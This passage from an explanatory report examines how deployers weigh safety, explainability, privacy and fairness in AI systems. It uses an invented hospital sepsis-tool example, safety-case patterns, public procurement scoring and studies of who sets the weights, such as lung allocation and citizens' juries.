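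Leaving privacy out of the formula has an equally strange result. Because sending data costs the hospital almost nothing, it would have to send the vendor any amount for the slightest gain in safety. Including privacy doesn't solve the problem either, because the disproportion factor would give it less weight than safety. With a factor of 2, the hospital would have to accept a privacy loss it valued at £100,000 for a safety gain worth £60,000.

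The guidance doesn't settle the question. The hospital's most sensible approach is probably to apply data protection law first, since that law has its own proportionality test. It can then count the money it spends on protecting the data as an ordinary cost and justify any remaining loss of privacy in a separate argument.

Explainability is less of a problem, because much of its value in this setting lies in safety. If clinicians can't tell that an alert is wrong, they may treat a patient who doesn't need treatment, and that harm counts as a risk in the comparison. The comparison leaves out explainability's other benefits, such as letting patients know the reason for a treatment, so these need a separate argument, as privacy does.

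### Arguments that cover several properties

Despotou and Kelly use the ALARP rule as a model for handling conflicts between properties. Under that rule, the tolerable level of risk depends on cost. They suggest that developers similarly set the acceptable level of each property by considering the others. Their work is about dependability, which is close to trustworthiness.

Despotou and Kelly propose a separate part of the argument, or module, for each property, and a trade-off module that the others refer to as context. They reject a tree that places three claims under the top one (that the system is acceptably safe, acceptably secure and acceptably fast) because it has no place to record how the claims affect one another. A change that makes the system more secure, for example, may also make it too slow. In the hospital's case, the explainability module would contain the claim that B's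 explanations are acceptable given the reasons in the trade-off module for preferring a more reliable tool. If a new version of B caught fewer cases, the hospital would have to review the explainability claim too, even if the explanations had not changed.

Despotou and Kelly doubt that AHP, the method of comparing criteria in pairs, can supply those reasons. Its numbers don't show why people chose them, and it assumes the objectives are independent. They prefer a method from software design in which the people involved describe scenarios and discuss how each design would cope with them. A hospital might consider laboratory results arriving two hours late on a Sunday night. A second method then estimates the cost and benefit of each solution. The first criticism of AHP applies to any set of weights without reasons, but a panel can easily write its reasons next to the weights. Despotou and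 Kelly outline the structure without working through a real conflict, and say substantial work remains.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, put a broader claim at the top of the tree, that using the system will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The people making the argument go through these steps:

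1. They list the groups that the system affects and the benefits to each, with their likelihood and importance.
2. They list the remaining risks to each group. Invasions of privacy and discrimination count as harms here, alongside physical injury.
3. They list the limits on each group's autonomy, such as having no chance to consent or no way to stop the system.
4. They look for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risks, receive a minimal benefit without compensation, or have its autonomy unduly limited.
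5. They check that the system would not entrench existing inequalities.
6. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the resulting distribution and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it.

In this scheme, transparency, which includes explainability, has a supporting role in helping people secure benefits, avoid harm, protect autonomy and judge whether the distribution is fair. A loss of explainability therefore has to appear in the safety case as a greater risk to some group or a limit on that group's autonomy.

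Porter and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imagined driverless taxi service. The groups might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality drops below an agreed level, the developers and operator guarantee users' privacy, and human taxi drivers get retraining or other work. The record of the trade-off is a list of conditions instead of a score, and anyone can later check whether the operator has kept them.

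The next table applies the first three steps to the hospital's choice of B over C.

| Invented hospital example | What the group gains from B | What the group loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | B catches six more cases in every 100 | Identifiable data go to the vendor |
| Patients who do not | Nothing | Identifiable data go to the vendor, and clinicians spot fewer wrong alerts |
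| Clinicians | Fewer missed cases | Wrong alerts are harder to recognise |

With these groups, B seems to fail because the second group bears only risks. B may pass if the hospital defines groups by what it knows in advance, such as age or type of surgery, because nobody knows on admission who will develop sepsis and every patient therefore gains some protection. Patients with a very low risk of sepsis would still gain little, and the hospital might decide to leave them out of the system. How a deployer defines the groups can therefore decide the result, just as how it divides criteria can change the weights.

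Unlike a weighted sum, this approach does not let one group's gains make up for another group's losses. Its weakness is the last step. Porter and colleagues want a distribution that requires no unpalatable compromise from anyone, but in many real conflicts any choice will be unpalatable to someone. They distinguish a reasonable rejection from a mere objection but give no rule for when the groups disagree about what is reasonable. They suggest including an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from dominating. They also acknowledge that methods for measuring non-physical harms and limits on autonomy are still lacking. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the same pattern to AI voice agents in healthcare.

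*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines the ethical and technical arguments. BIG stands for balanced (considering safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity), integrated (connecting social and ethical claims to technical ones) and grounded (relying on established safety practice). Arguments about the whole system and its AI components support the ethics argument of Porter and colleagues, which deals with conflicts between values. The main advantage for a deployer is being able to trace a technical result to the people it affects. If a test showed that B let more faults pass silently at night, the hospital could find every claim about patients that depended on the old figure.

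### An argument for choosing B over C

In the invented hospital example, choosing B over C raises the share of sepsis cases caught from 80% to 86%. It also lowers the share of wrong alerts spotted from 80% to 62% and sends the vendor 12 identifiable data fields instead of none. The top claim might be that, despite these losses, the tested version of B is acceptable on adult wards at the tested alarm threshold. The table gives the main supporting claims.

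| Claim in the invented hospital example | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| B catches more cases than C in time to treat them | A test of both tools on the same patients | The difference disappears in a larger test |
| Fewer than 1% of B's faults pass without a warning | A test with about 10,000 deliberate faults | A type of fault that the test left out |
| The lost explainability is acceptable | Records of what clinicians do after right and wrong alerts | Serious harm from wrong alerts, or too many right alerts dismissed |
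| Sending 12 fields is acceptable | A data protection impact assessment and contract limits on storage | B works as well with fewer fields |
| No available option avoids these losses | Tests of other settings and written answers from vendors | C catches as many cases at an alert level that staff can handle |

The first claim is weaker than it looks because chance alone could plausibly produce a six-point difference in a test with 200 sepsis cases. If the difference stayed at six points, the hospital would need about 300 cases to reasonably rule out chance, or perhaps fewer if it compared the tools patient by patient.

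To judge the claim about explainability, the hospital has to work out how the loss affects patients. If each tool raises 300 alerts for every 100 patients who develop sepsis, as before, B gives 214 wrong alerts, and clinicians fail to recognise about 81 of them as wrong. C gives 220 wrong alerts, and clinicians fail to recognise 44. By choosing B, the hospital catches six more cases of sepsis but responds to about 37 more wrong alerts.

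The exchange is easy to defend if the response is an extra blood test, but harder if clinicians immediately start strong antibiotics, which can have serious side effects. On these two effects alone, B is better if an unnecessary response does less than about a sixth of the harm of a missed case. The panel's weights imply a much lower figure. They treat the lost explainability as equal to 1.2 missed cases in every 100, so each additional unnecessary response counts about a thirtieth as much as a missed case. Clinicians may not have considered that figure when they gave the weights, and the safety case lets them check it.

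Poor explanations can also lead clinicians to dismiss correct alerts. If they dismissed 6 of B's 86 correct alerts, or about 7%, and none of C's, B's advantage in treating sepsis would disappear. The hospital's original test recorded only how many wrong alerts clinicians spotted, so the hospital also needs to measure how many correct alerts they dismiss before it can make the claim. If they dismissed 10% of B's correct alerts, the hospital would have to improve the explanations, train staff or choose another tool.

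The last claim in the table serves the same purpose as the conditions that a deployer overriding a principle must look for a better alternative and keep the infringement small. It is also the easiest claim for an outsider to test. For example, a rival vendor could show that C catches 86% of cases with 20 more alerts per 100 sepsis patients. The hospital would then have to explain why its staff couldn't handle the extra alerts.

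### Criticisms of safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. A hospital team that has spent months choosing B will look for evidence in its favour and may explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has raised this objection and argues that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. Confirmation bias is a particular risk when justifying a trade-off, because a team can nearly always find a reason to accept a loss.

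The best-known warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which Feakins and colleagues cite, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor left more than 40% of the hazards open, and an independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports.

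Supporters of safety cases had seen similar problems. In a 2008 article asking whether safety cases were working, Kelly, who helped develop GSN, described cases that left out uncomfortable facts so that nobody would have to redesign the system, cases that nobody opened after approval, and elaborate diagrams that gave readers too much confidence. GSN's tree notation makes gaps easier to find only if readers look for them.

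The usual replies are to appoint an independent reviewer and to state in advance what would defeat each claim. The Nimrod case shows that a reviewer who doesn't read the evidence offers little protection. Stating the defeaters in advance seems more useful, because it limits the team's freedom to reinterpret a bad result. If the hospital writes down that a 7% dismissal rate would cancel B's advantage, it can't easily describe 10% as satisfactory later. A team could still list only defeaters that it expects its claims to survive, so the hospital should let someone who prefers C add to the list.

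Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also weak. Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison, and governments tend to introduce safety cases together with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also transferred offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes. Experience from aviation or oil platforms may not apply to AI products, which vendors can change with a software update.

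Defenders can answer that a safety case may be useful even if nobody can measure its effect on accidents. Porter and colleagues suggest more modest signs that their pattern works: people can complete it, it uncovers issues that other methods miss, and it leads to concrete improvements. A deployer can observe all of these. In the hospital example, the safety case revealed that nobody had measured how often clinicians dismiss correct alerts, and that the test was too small to show that B catches more sepsis than C. If a safety case doesn't change the tests, the settings or the choice of tool, the hospital has good reason to suspect it was only paperwork.

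## What procurement records show about priorities in practice

Public bodies that buy AI systems through open competition usually have to tell bidders in advance how they will choose. Their tender documents are among the few places where outsiders can see a deployer's priorities as numbers, since private companies rarely publish theirs. But many notices divide the points only between "quality" and "price", and public bodies acquire a lot of AI without competition.

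### How a tender ranks bids

A tender normally has pass-or-fail requirements, which work like floors. The buyer also publishes award criteria with the points available for each, which serve as weights, and evaluators rate every remaining bid on every criterion. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook*, a template for agencies in the US capital, uses ratings from 0 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent) and converts them into points:

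score = points available × rating / 5

A bid rated "good" (4) on a 40-point criterion therefore gets 32 points. Price usually has its own formula. A common one gives the cheapest bid full points and the others proportionally fewer:

price score = points available × lowest price / price of the bid

The next table applies both formulas to an invented tender with two bidders.

| Invented tender | Points available | Bidder X | Bidder Y |
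|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 | £1.00 million: 30 | £1.25 million: 24 |
| Function | 65 | Good: 52 | Good: 52 |
| Fairness | 5 | Unacceptable: 0 | Excellent: 5 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 81 |

Bid X wins even though its fairness is rated unacceptable and bid Y's is rated excellent, because X leads by 6 points on price and fairness is worth at most 5. In general, a criterion worth *p* points cannot change the winner if one bid leads by more than *p* points on all the other criteria combined. A single step in the function rating is worth 13 points, more than twice the whole range for fairness.

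Fairness would probably have even less influence in practice, because competing bids seldom score at opposite ends of the scale. If X were rated acceptable (3) and Y good (4), Y would gain a 1-point advantage, which a price about 3% higher than X's would cancel. Swing weighting can't easily prevent this, because the buyer publishes its points before it sees the bids.

The price formula can also cause rank reversal. Suppose a third bidder, Z, offers a poor product (rated 1 on function and 0 on fairness) for £0.5 million. Z gets only 43 points, but its low price reduces X's price score to 15 and Y's to 12. Y now beats X 69 to 67, even though neither has changed its bid.

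A minimum rating would protect fairness better than a few extra points. If the buyer rejected every bid rated below 3 on fairness, X would be excluded at any price. Points alone are therefore an unreliable guide to a buyer's priorities, because a property that earns no points may still be a strict requirement.

The District of Columbia's template gives up to 75 points to technical criteria and 25 to price. The technical subfactors include interpretability and ethical considerations, which include bias. Each agency decides how many points each subfactor gets. If an agency divided the 75 points equally among the three recommended factors, and then divided each factor's points equally among its subfactors, interpretability would get about 6 points and ethical considerations about 4.

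The template lets a high score on one subfactor offset a low score on another. In its worked example, a bid rated "good" on one 20-point subfactor and "poor" on another gets 20 points out of 40, although "poor" means that the bid has major deficiencies. The total only guides the award, so officials can reject a high-scoring bid that has a serious weakness. When they do, outsiders find it harder to tell which priorities decided the result.

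### The points in a British tender

In October 2025 the UK government departments for science and technology (DSIT) and for housing and local government (MHCLG) opened a tender, worth an estimated £10 million, for an AI tool that recommends decisions on planning applications such as house extensions. Their *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025) sets draft weights of 40% for a live demonstration, 30% for seven other parts combined and 10% for social value. It does not itemise the remaining 20%, which is presumably for price, since bidders must also submit a commercial proposal.

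For most parts, the document lists the requirements but not how many points each one is worth. The figures in the table are therefore estimates that give equal weight to each requirement within a part.

| Draft UK planning tender | Pass-or-fail requirement | Estimated points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, features and usability in the demonstration | Accessibility only | 24 |
| Price | No | 20 |
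| Reliability | No | 11 |
| Explainability | No | 9 |
| Security | Yes | 0.6 |
| Privacy | Yes | 0.4 |
| Fairness | No | 0.3 |

Security and privacy earn almost no points because the departments treat them mainly as minimum requirements. The tool must comply with data protection law, have a cyber security certificate, and keep its data in the UK or another approved jurisdiction. Some of these requirements are flexible at the first stage, when a supplier can pass by promising to obtain a certificate later or by giving an explanation the department accepts.

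Fairness has no minimum threshold and carries few points. The tool must avoid bias in its training data and outputs, but this is one of 27 functional requirements that share 9 points. Under the price formula above, a bid 2% above the cheapest would lose more points than a perfect result on bias could earn. An accessibility standard protects users with disabilities but doesn't test whether the tool treats applicants equally.

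Explainability does much better because the demonstration tests it. Bidders run their tools on real planning cases without seeing what officials decided. Evaluators then check how closely the recommendations match those decisions and whether the tool cites the relevant policies and documents. The buyer gets results on its own cases and doesn't have to rely on vendors' figures.

Agreement with past decisions is a doubtful measure of quality. If planning officers had treated some applicants unfairly, a tool that copied them would gain on a requirement worth about 8 points and lose at most a third of a point for bias. The departments could have tested for such bias by including pairs of cases that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision.

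These weights were provisional. The invitation to tender, Hall's *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (2025), followed in December and contains the final criteria.

### Notices that mention only quality and price

Most notices give much less detail. The next table shows the award criteria in five notices for medical AI on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement website.

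| UK notice | Quality or technical | Price | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS platform for AI in medical imaging | 60 | 30 | Social value 10 |
| Prostate imaging product for the same platform | 60 | 30 | Cultural fit 10 |
| Imaging software, including diagnostic AI | 50 | 40 | Social value 10 |
| AI software and imaging equipment (2021) | 80 | 20 | None |
| Chest X-ray AI for NHS Scotland (2022) | 100 | 0 | None |

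None of the five has a separate criterion for safety, privacy, fairness or explainability, although the Find a Tender notice for the prostate product gives 10 points to "cultural fit". Trustworthiness properties may well count towards quality, but a reader can't tell how much. The Find a Tender notice for the chest X-ray software describes the quality criterion only as "as per procurement docs". It gives price a zero, but NHS Scotland probably didn't ignore cost, because the notice sets up a list of suppliers from which NHS bodies can buy later.

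The weight for price ranges from 20 to 40 points in the other notices, but they cover different things. The Find a Tender notice that gives price 40 points also covers ultrasound and operating-theatre software, so that weight was not chosen for diagnostic AI in particular.

British buyers usually use "social value" to mean the wider benefits of a contract, such as local jobs and training. A vendor can provide those while selling a biased product, so the points a buyer gives to social value don't reliably show how much it prioritises fairness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) found that the guidance and legislation for UK councils use many different terms for benefits to society, which it grouped under five themes, including fairness, transparency and public engagement. Two councils could therefore give social value the same points and reward quite different things.

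Some records also cover many later purchases. A framework agreement, for example, sets terms and approves suppliers for a group of public bodies. Under the framework in the 2021 Find a Tender notice, customers can buy directly from approved suppliers or hold a further competition. A hospital that buys directly relies on priorities somebody else set, perhaps for different patients. This could affect a lot of spending. Digital Health's *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026) describes a new framework with eight categories, from radiology to predictive analytics.

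Six British examples and an American template are too few to show what is normal, even in the UK, and they are no evidence about EU or Canadian practice. Systematic counts of the points in AI tenders are hard to find. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that buyers rarely turn principles such as transparency and human oversight into explicit requirements. The notices above fit that claim, but the paper is conceptual, draws on earlier literature and does not count tenders.

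### How seven US cities buy AI

Interviews can reveal priorities that notices leave out. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on vendors.

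The cities bought AI with the same procedures they used for everything else. In one city, ten evaluators gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A vendor could score well on those two criteria and still sell a system that makes many more mistakes for one group than another.

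In separate reviews, IT staff typically checked security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. These reviews suit ordinary software, which buyers usually assume will do what its programmers intended. They don't normally cover whether a model's predictions are valid or whether the model will work on people unlike those in its training data. In one city, the staff who bought a chatbot never discussed the risk of inaccurate answers with the vendor.

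Cost mattered a great deal to city employees, who described themselves as stewards of taxpayers' money. Several recalled rejecting an AI system because it was too expensive. Privacy was a stated priority in only a few cities, mostly those that already had a privacy programme or rules on surveillance. Employees in cities without such policies spoke more positively about AI for policing. This suggests that a city's priorities for AI depend partly on the programmes and policies it already has.

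Low cost also let purchases avoid review. Cities allow staff to make small purchases without a competition, often with a government payment card, because they treat price as a rough measure of risk, which works badly for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have disclosed residents' information to its vendor. Donations can avoid competition too, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software. Cities can also join a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing its terms.

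Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside formal competitions. This is plausible because many tools are free or cheap, but it rests on interviews rather than a count of purchases. The researchers also recruited their sample through professional contacts, and it leans towards large cities. If the conclusion is right, better award criteria would affect only a minority of acquisitions, though probably the more expensive ones.

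Three cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. Its effect depended on whether reviewers could stop a purchase, because a veto made their criteria minimum requirements. In one city that required approval, an IT director refused to buy from a vendor that called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

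### When vendors supply no results

Many public buyers ask vendors to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about a system, including its purpose, training data, performance and bias. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local public bodies, created the form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with 19 vendors and public employees. Two researchers used a three-point scale to score how much the answers disclosed.

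Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as word error rate. On training data, 22 of the 39 received the lowest mark, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not identify what the images showed. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 got the top mark for that.

The results that vendors did report were hard to compare, and none came from a publicly available dataset. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing, and another reported a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. A buyer could not use these figures to decide which product makes fewer mistakes.

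Vendors have reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, where competitors can read them, and some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to advertise. Vendors might reveal more in a confidential tender. But these vendors chose to complete a transparency form, so others may disclose even less.

Even if a buyer gives reliability half of all the points, evaluators cannot score it on performance results that vendors haven't reported. If a buyer picked three of the 39 vendors at random, the chance that all three had reported any performance figure would be about 9%. Without those figures, evaluators would probably rate the vendors' descriptions instead, which would favor vendors who write well.

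How a buyer scores missing test results can decide which vendor wins. Suppose a tender gives fairness 20 points. One vendor reports that its accuracy differs by 6 percentage points between two groups, and evaluators rate this as acceptable (3 out of 5), for 12 points. A rival reports no figures but describes an impressive fairness programme, and evaluators rate it as good (4 out of 5), for 16 points. The vendor that reported its results is then 4 points behind. If the buyer gives no points for an answer without results, that vendor leads by 12 points, but a vendor could still choose a dataset that makes its results look better.

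The most reliable solution is for the buyer to run the test, as the planning departments intended to do when measuring agreement with officers' decisions. A smaller buyer could require results on a dataset it supplies, or share the cost of testing with others. Johnson and colleagues found that employees wanted independent certification for much the same reason. Even those who knew which figures to ask for often couldn't tell whether the answers were good enough.

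### What rules and standards require about criteria

Procurement law mostly regulates how clearly buyers state their criteria, not which properties they favour. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies choose the most advantageous tender, which need not be the cheapest. Award criteria must relate to the contract and be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate. Buyers must state whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid and indicate the criteria's relative importance by percentages, a ranking or another method. A UK buyer could therefore make fairness either a minimum requirement or a factor weighed against others.

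EU procurement law also requires buyers to publish the weights of their award criteria. Buyers can give these as ranges, or list the criteria in order of importance if weighting is impossible for objective reasons. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (2025) predicts that authorities that must assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights will give more weight to bids with strong safeguards, but that duty does not apply until December 2027. In *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) sees a need for a different approach to regulating the public sector's use of trustworthy AI.

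US federal agencies must disclose their main evaluation factors, how important each is, and how the non-price factors combined compare with price. They can describe importance in words, so a notice may not assign points. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, concentrates on contract terms. It directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to keep the ability to test and monitor what they buy. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Because these are contractual conditions, a low price cannot compensate for failing them.

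A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025. The clauses have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They cover matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and audits, but contain no award criteria. IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, sets out a process for buying AI, from defining the problem to evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract, but buyers decide how much weight to give each criterion.

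Practical guides go further in suggesting criteria. The Open Contracting Partnership's *14 evaluation tips* include explainability and the handling of bias, and warn buyers not to look only at accuracy. The Georgia Technology Authority's *GS-25-002 Procurement of AI Tools Guidelines for Responsible Use* recommend a standard scoring system and evaluators with expertise in AI, ethics and procurement. Both could help a buyer notice a missing criterion, but neither requires the buyer to give that criterion enough points to affect the award.

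Abbasi and colleagues offer three useful ways to turn a principle into tender terms. A buyer can make it a mandatory requirement, an evaluation criterion or a condition for accepting the finished system. For explainability, a council could require reasons for every recommendation, give points for how clear those reasons are, and have its staff test them before the system goes live. The three work together because the points only have to distinguish between products that already meet the minimum.

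### Contract terms for testing, audit and exit

In a tender, buyers mostly score vendors' promises, so the contract has to give them a way to check those promises. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system at all, because vendors kept it behind a paywall. Several city employees regretted the terms after problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

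The planning tender includes two tests before the main commitment. Shortlisted bidders build a prototype for the demonstration, and the winner then runs a three-month pilot with one or two local planning authorities. MHCLG can end the project after the pilot. As a different safeguard, the AI products on the NHS imaging platform listed on Find a Tender first run in shadow mode, without affecting patients' care.

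Ongoing tests need agreed measures and consequences. The planning tender's draft service levels cover availability, response times and technical support, but not wrong recommendations or differences between groups of applicants. A vendor could therefore meet every service level with a biased tool. The Procurement Act generally requires buyers to publish at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million, so a UK buyer could make one of them the error rate for the worst-served group. The contract should also state who runs the test, on which cases, and what happens if the result is too poor.

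To audit a system, the buyer needs access to records and results. The planning tender requires a permanent log of each assessment, the officer's review, the final decision and the model version used. The GovAI Coalition's contract addendum lets governments monitor and audit performance and obliges vendors to deal with incidents. Such terms are worth negotiating early, since vendors in the US study refused requests for accuracy figures by demographic group. Vendors can also change a product after the sale. The District of Columbia requires them to report changes to their AI, and officials may then update the risk analysis or modify the contract.

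Leaving a vendor can be difficult even when the contract allows it. Some cities could not switch off AI features that vendors had added to software the cities already depended on. The planning tender reduces this risk by requiring the tool to work with more than one model provider, giving the government ownership of new intellectual property, and requiring the supplier to document the system and pass on its knowledge. But the supplier keeps the rights to its existing models, so a replacement might behave differently and would need new testing.

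A £10 million contract gives a buyer the power to insist on such terms. The departments' tender requires bidders to accept the government's contract without negotiation, while a city employee who subscribes to a cheap online tool usually has to accept the vendor's contract. This difference can matter long after the purchase. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled systems that give early warnings about students, found that the procurement arrangement limited which fairness measures were possible later.

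## Who should set the weights

In the invented hospital example, one panel chose tool B because it judged that catching sepsis matters most. A panel with other members might have bought A or C, so the hospital needs a reason for letting these particular people decide. Five groups have some claim to decide: legislators and regulators, the hospital's managers, medical experts, the nurses and doctors who will receive the alerts, and the patients.

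### The case for each group

The table compares the groups on what they know, what harm they would suffer from a bad choice, who can hold them to account, and what might bias them.

| | Knowledge | Exposure to harm | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | Broad, but not of one ward | Little | To voters and courts | Lobbying and political pressure |
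| Managers | Budgets, contracts, legal duties | Money and reputation | To the board, regulators and courts | Savings and deadlines |
| Experts | What errors lead to | Little | To their profession | Research funding, ties to vendors |
| Staff who use the tool | Daily work with alerts | Workload and blame | To their employer and profession | Convenience, fear for their jobs |
| Patients | Effects on their own lives | Illness, death, loss of privacy | To nobody | Their own condition over other people's |

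Legislators have the best claim to speak for everyone, because voters can remove them. A law also stops a careless lender from undercutting a careful one. But laws are much better suited to setting minimum standards than weights, because a weight depends on how much the available options differ, which no legislature can know in advance.

Managers can argue that they should set the weights because they answer for the decision. They sign the contract, face the regulator after an accident, and can compare the tool with other uses of the money. However, the savings from a cheaper tool go to their budget, while patients suffer from the cases it misses. Leaving the decision to the project team is worse. Sanderson and colleagues warn that without an organisational policy, team members may settle trade-offs according to their personal preferences.

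The best argument for having experts set the weights is that a preference based on a factual mistake should count for little. Someone who doesn't know how fast sepsis kills can't sensibly judge how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. But staff know things that experts and managers may miss, such as whether a nurse on a night shift has time to read an explanation.

Patients have a claim to help set the weights because they bear most of the harm, and only they can say how much a loss of privacy would matter to them. For public services, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) adds that public resources pay for systems that are supposed to serve the public. But patients differ, and one who helps choose a bad tool is not accountable to the others.

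### Judging performance and judging importance

Whether delayed treatment raises the risk of death is a factual question, and a sepsis specialist's answer deserves more trust than a patient's. Deciding how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics to accept to catch one more case requires weighing one harm against another. The specialist can describe both harms, but medical training doesn't settle how much each should count.

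The US system for allocating donated lungs shows how an organisation can separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. It uses a points score, not AI, but its designers faced the same problem. *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, from UNOS, the non-profit that worked on the score, describes a deliberate attempt to make this separation. The team first estimated the weights implied by the existing rules from how those rules had ranked patients for thousands of past donations. It then used AHP to have doctors, patients and others compare six attributes in pairs.

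Nearly 200 people took part, according to the minutes of the national transplant network's lung committee (OPTN, 2020). The committee's members had answered the same questions.

| Weight in the US lung score | Existing rules (estimated) | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient placement, such as short distances | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Priority for children | 4% | 26% | 22% |

The 81% figure shocked many people in the field because nobody had quantified this before. If an organisation never discusses its weights, its rules still imply some, possibly ones that hardly anyone would defend.

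The committee and the community disagreed about how much weight to give medical urgency and survival after a transplant. Comparing only those two, the committee gave urgency about 75% of the weight and survival 25%. Every group in the community gave survival at least 44%, and several gave it about half. OPTN then had the committee discuss the different perspectives before repeating the exercise.

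Simulations in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) show what this disagreement involved. Under the existing rules, 435 people died on the waiting list over two simulated years. With 10% of the weight on efficient placement, 231 died if waiting-list survival counted twice as much as post-transplant survival, and 260 died if the two counted equally. Equal weights therefore led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list, but gave more transplants to the people likely to live longest afterwards. Experts can calculate both effects, but the calculation doesn't show whether the trade-off is right. Valapour and colleagues describe the key features of organ allocation as societal values, not clinical ones.

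The version of the score in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) weighted the two kinds of survival at 25% each, which is closer to the community's view than to the committee's first answer. The score later went into use, and a talk published by the Organ Donation Alliance (2024) covers findings from its first year.

The value judgments still depended partly on facts about the metrics. One person at the committee's meeting warned that participants might have been thinking of long-term survival, while the planned score counted only the first year after a transplant. The 2021 version counted five years. People should therefore see each metric's definition before they weight it.

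Doctors have watched patients die on the waiting list, which is a good reason for them to give evidence to the people who set the weights, but a weaker reason to give them more votes. They might argue that they understand urgency better than anyone, but a patient who received a transplant and died a year later would also have had relevant experience.

### What different groups put first

Groups prioritize different values, though not always the ones expected. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 743 people matched to the US census (516 after attention checks), 755 crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online (607), and 175 AI practitioners (140). Each person picked the five most important of 12 values. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and over 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability.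 Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often.

When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned towards fairness. More practitioners than members of the public described themselves as liberal-leaning (52% against 26%), and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. After they adjusted for politics, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics, the remaining difference on this trade-off was small enough to be due to chance. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance, so a deployer can't assume that a panel member from a minority will argue for fairness.

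Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter and may not be typical. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, also finds that practitioners' priorities often differ from those of end users. The gap may be small on specific trade-offs. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared language models' answers with those of practitioners and a US-representative sample, and found that the two human groups were highly aligned. The models were slightly closer to the practitioners than to the US sample, which is one reason not to substitute a model for a panel. Another is that a national average is weak evidence about the patients of one hospital.

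*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that had to choose between accuracy and explanation. Each jury brought 18 members of the British public together for five days in 2019 to question expert witnesses and vote.

| Votes of 36 jurors | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
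|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought that a correct decision could save a life and that patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. In recruitment, they doubted that a job had one best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn from the reasons for their rejection. The choice of witnesses may have affected this difference, because the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other scenarios were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff.

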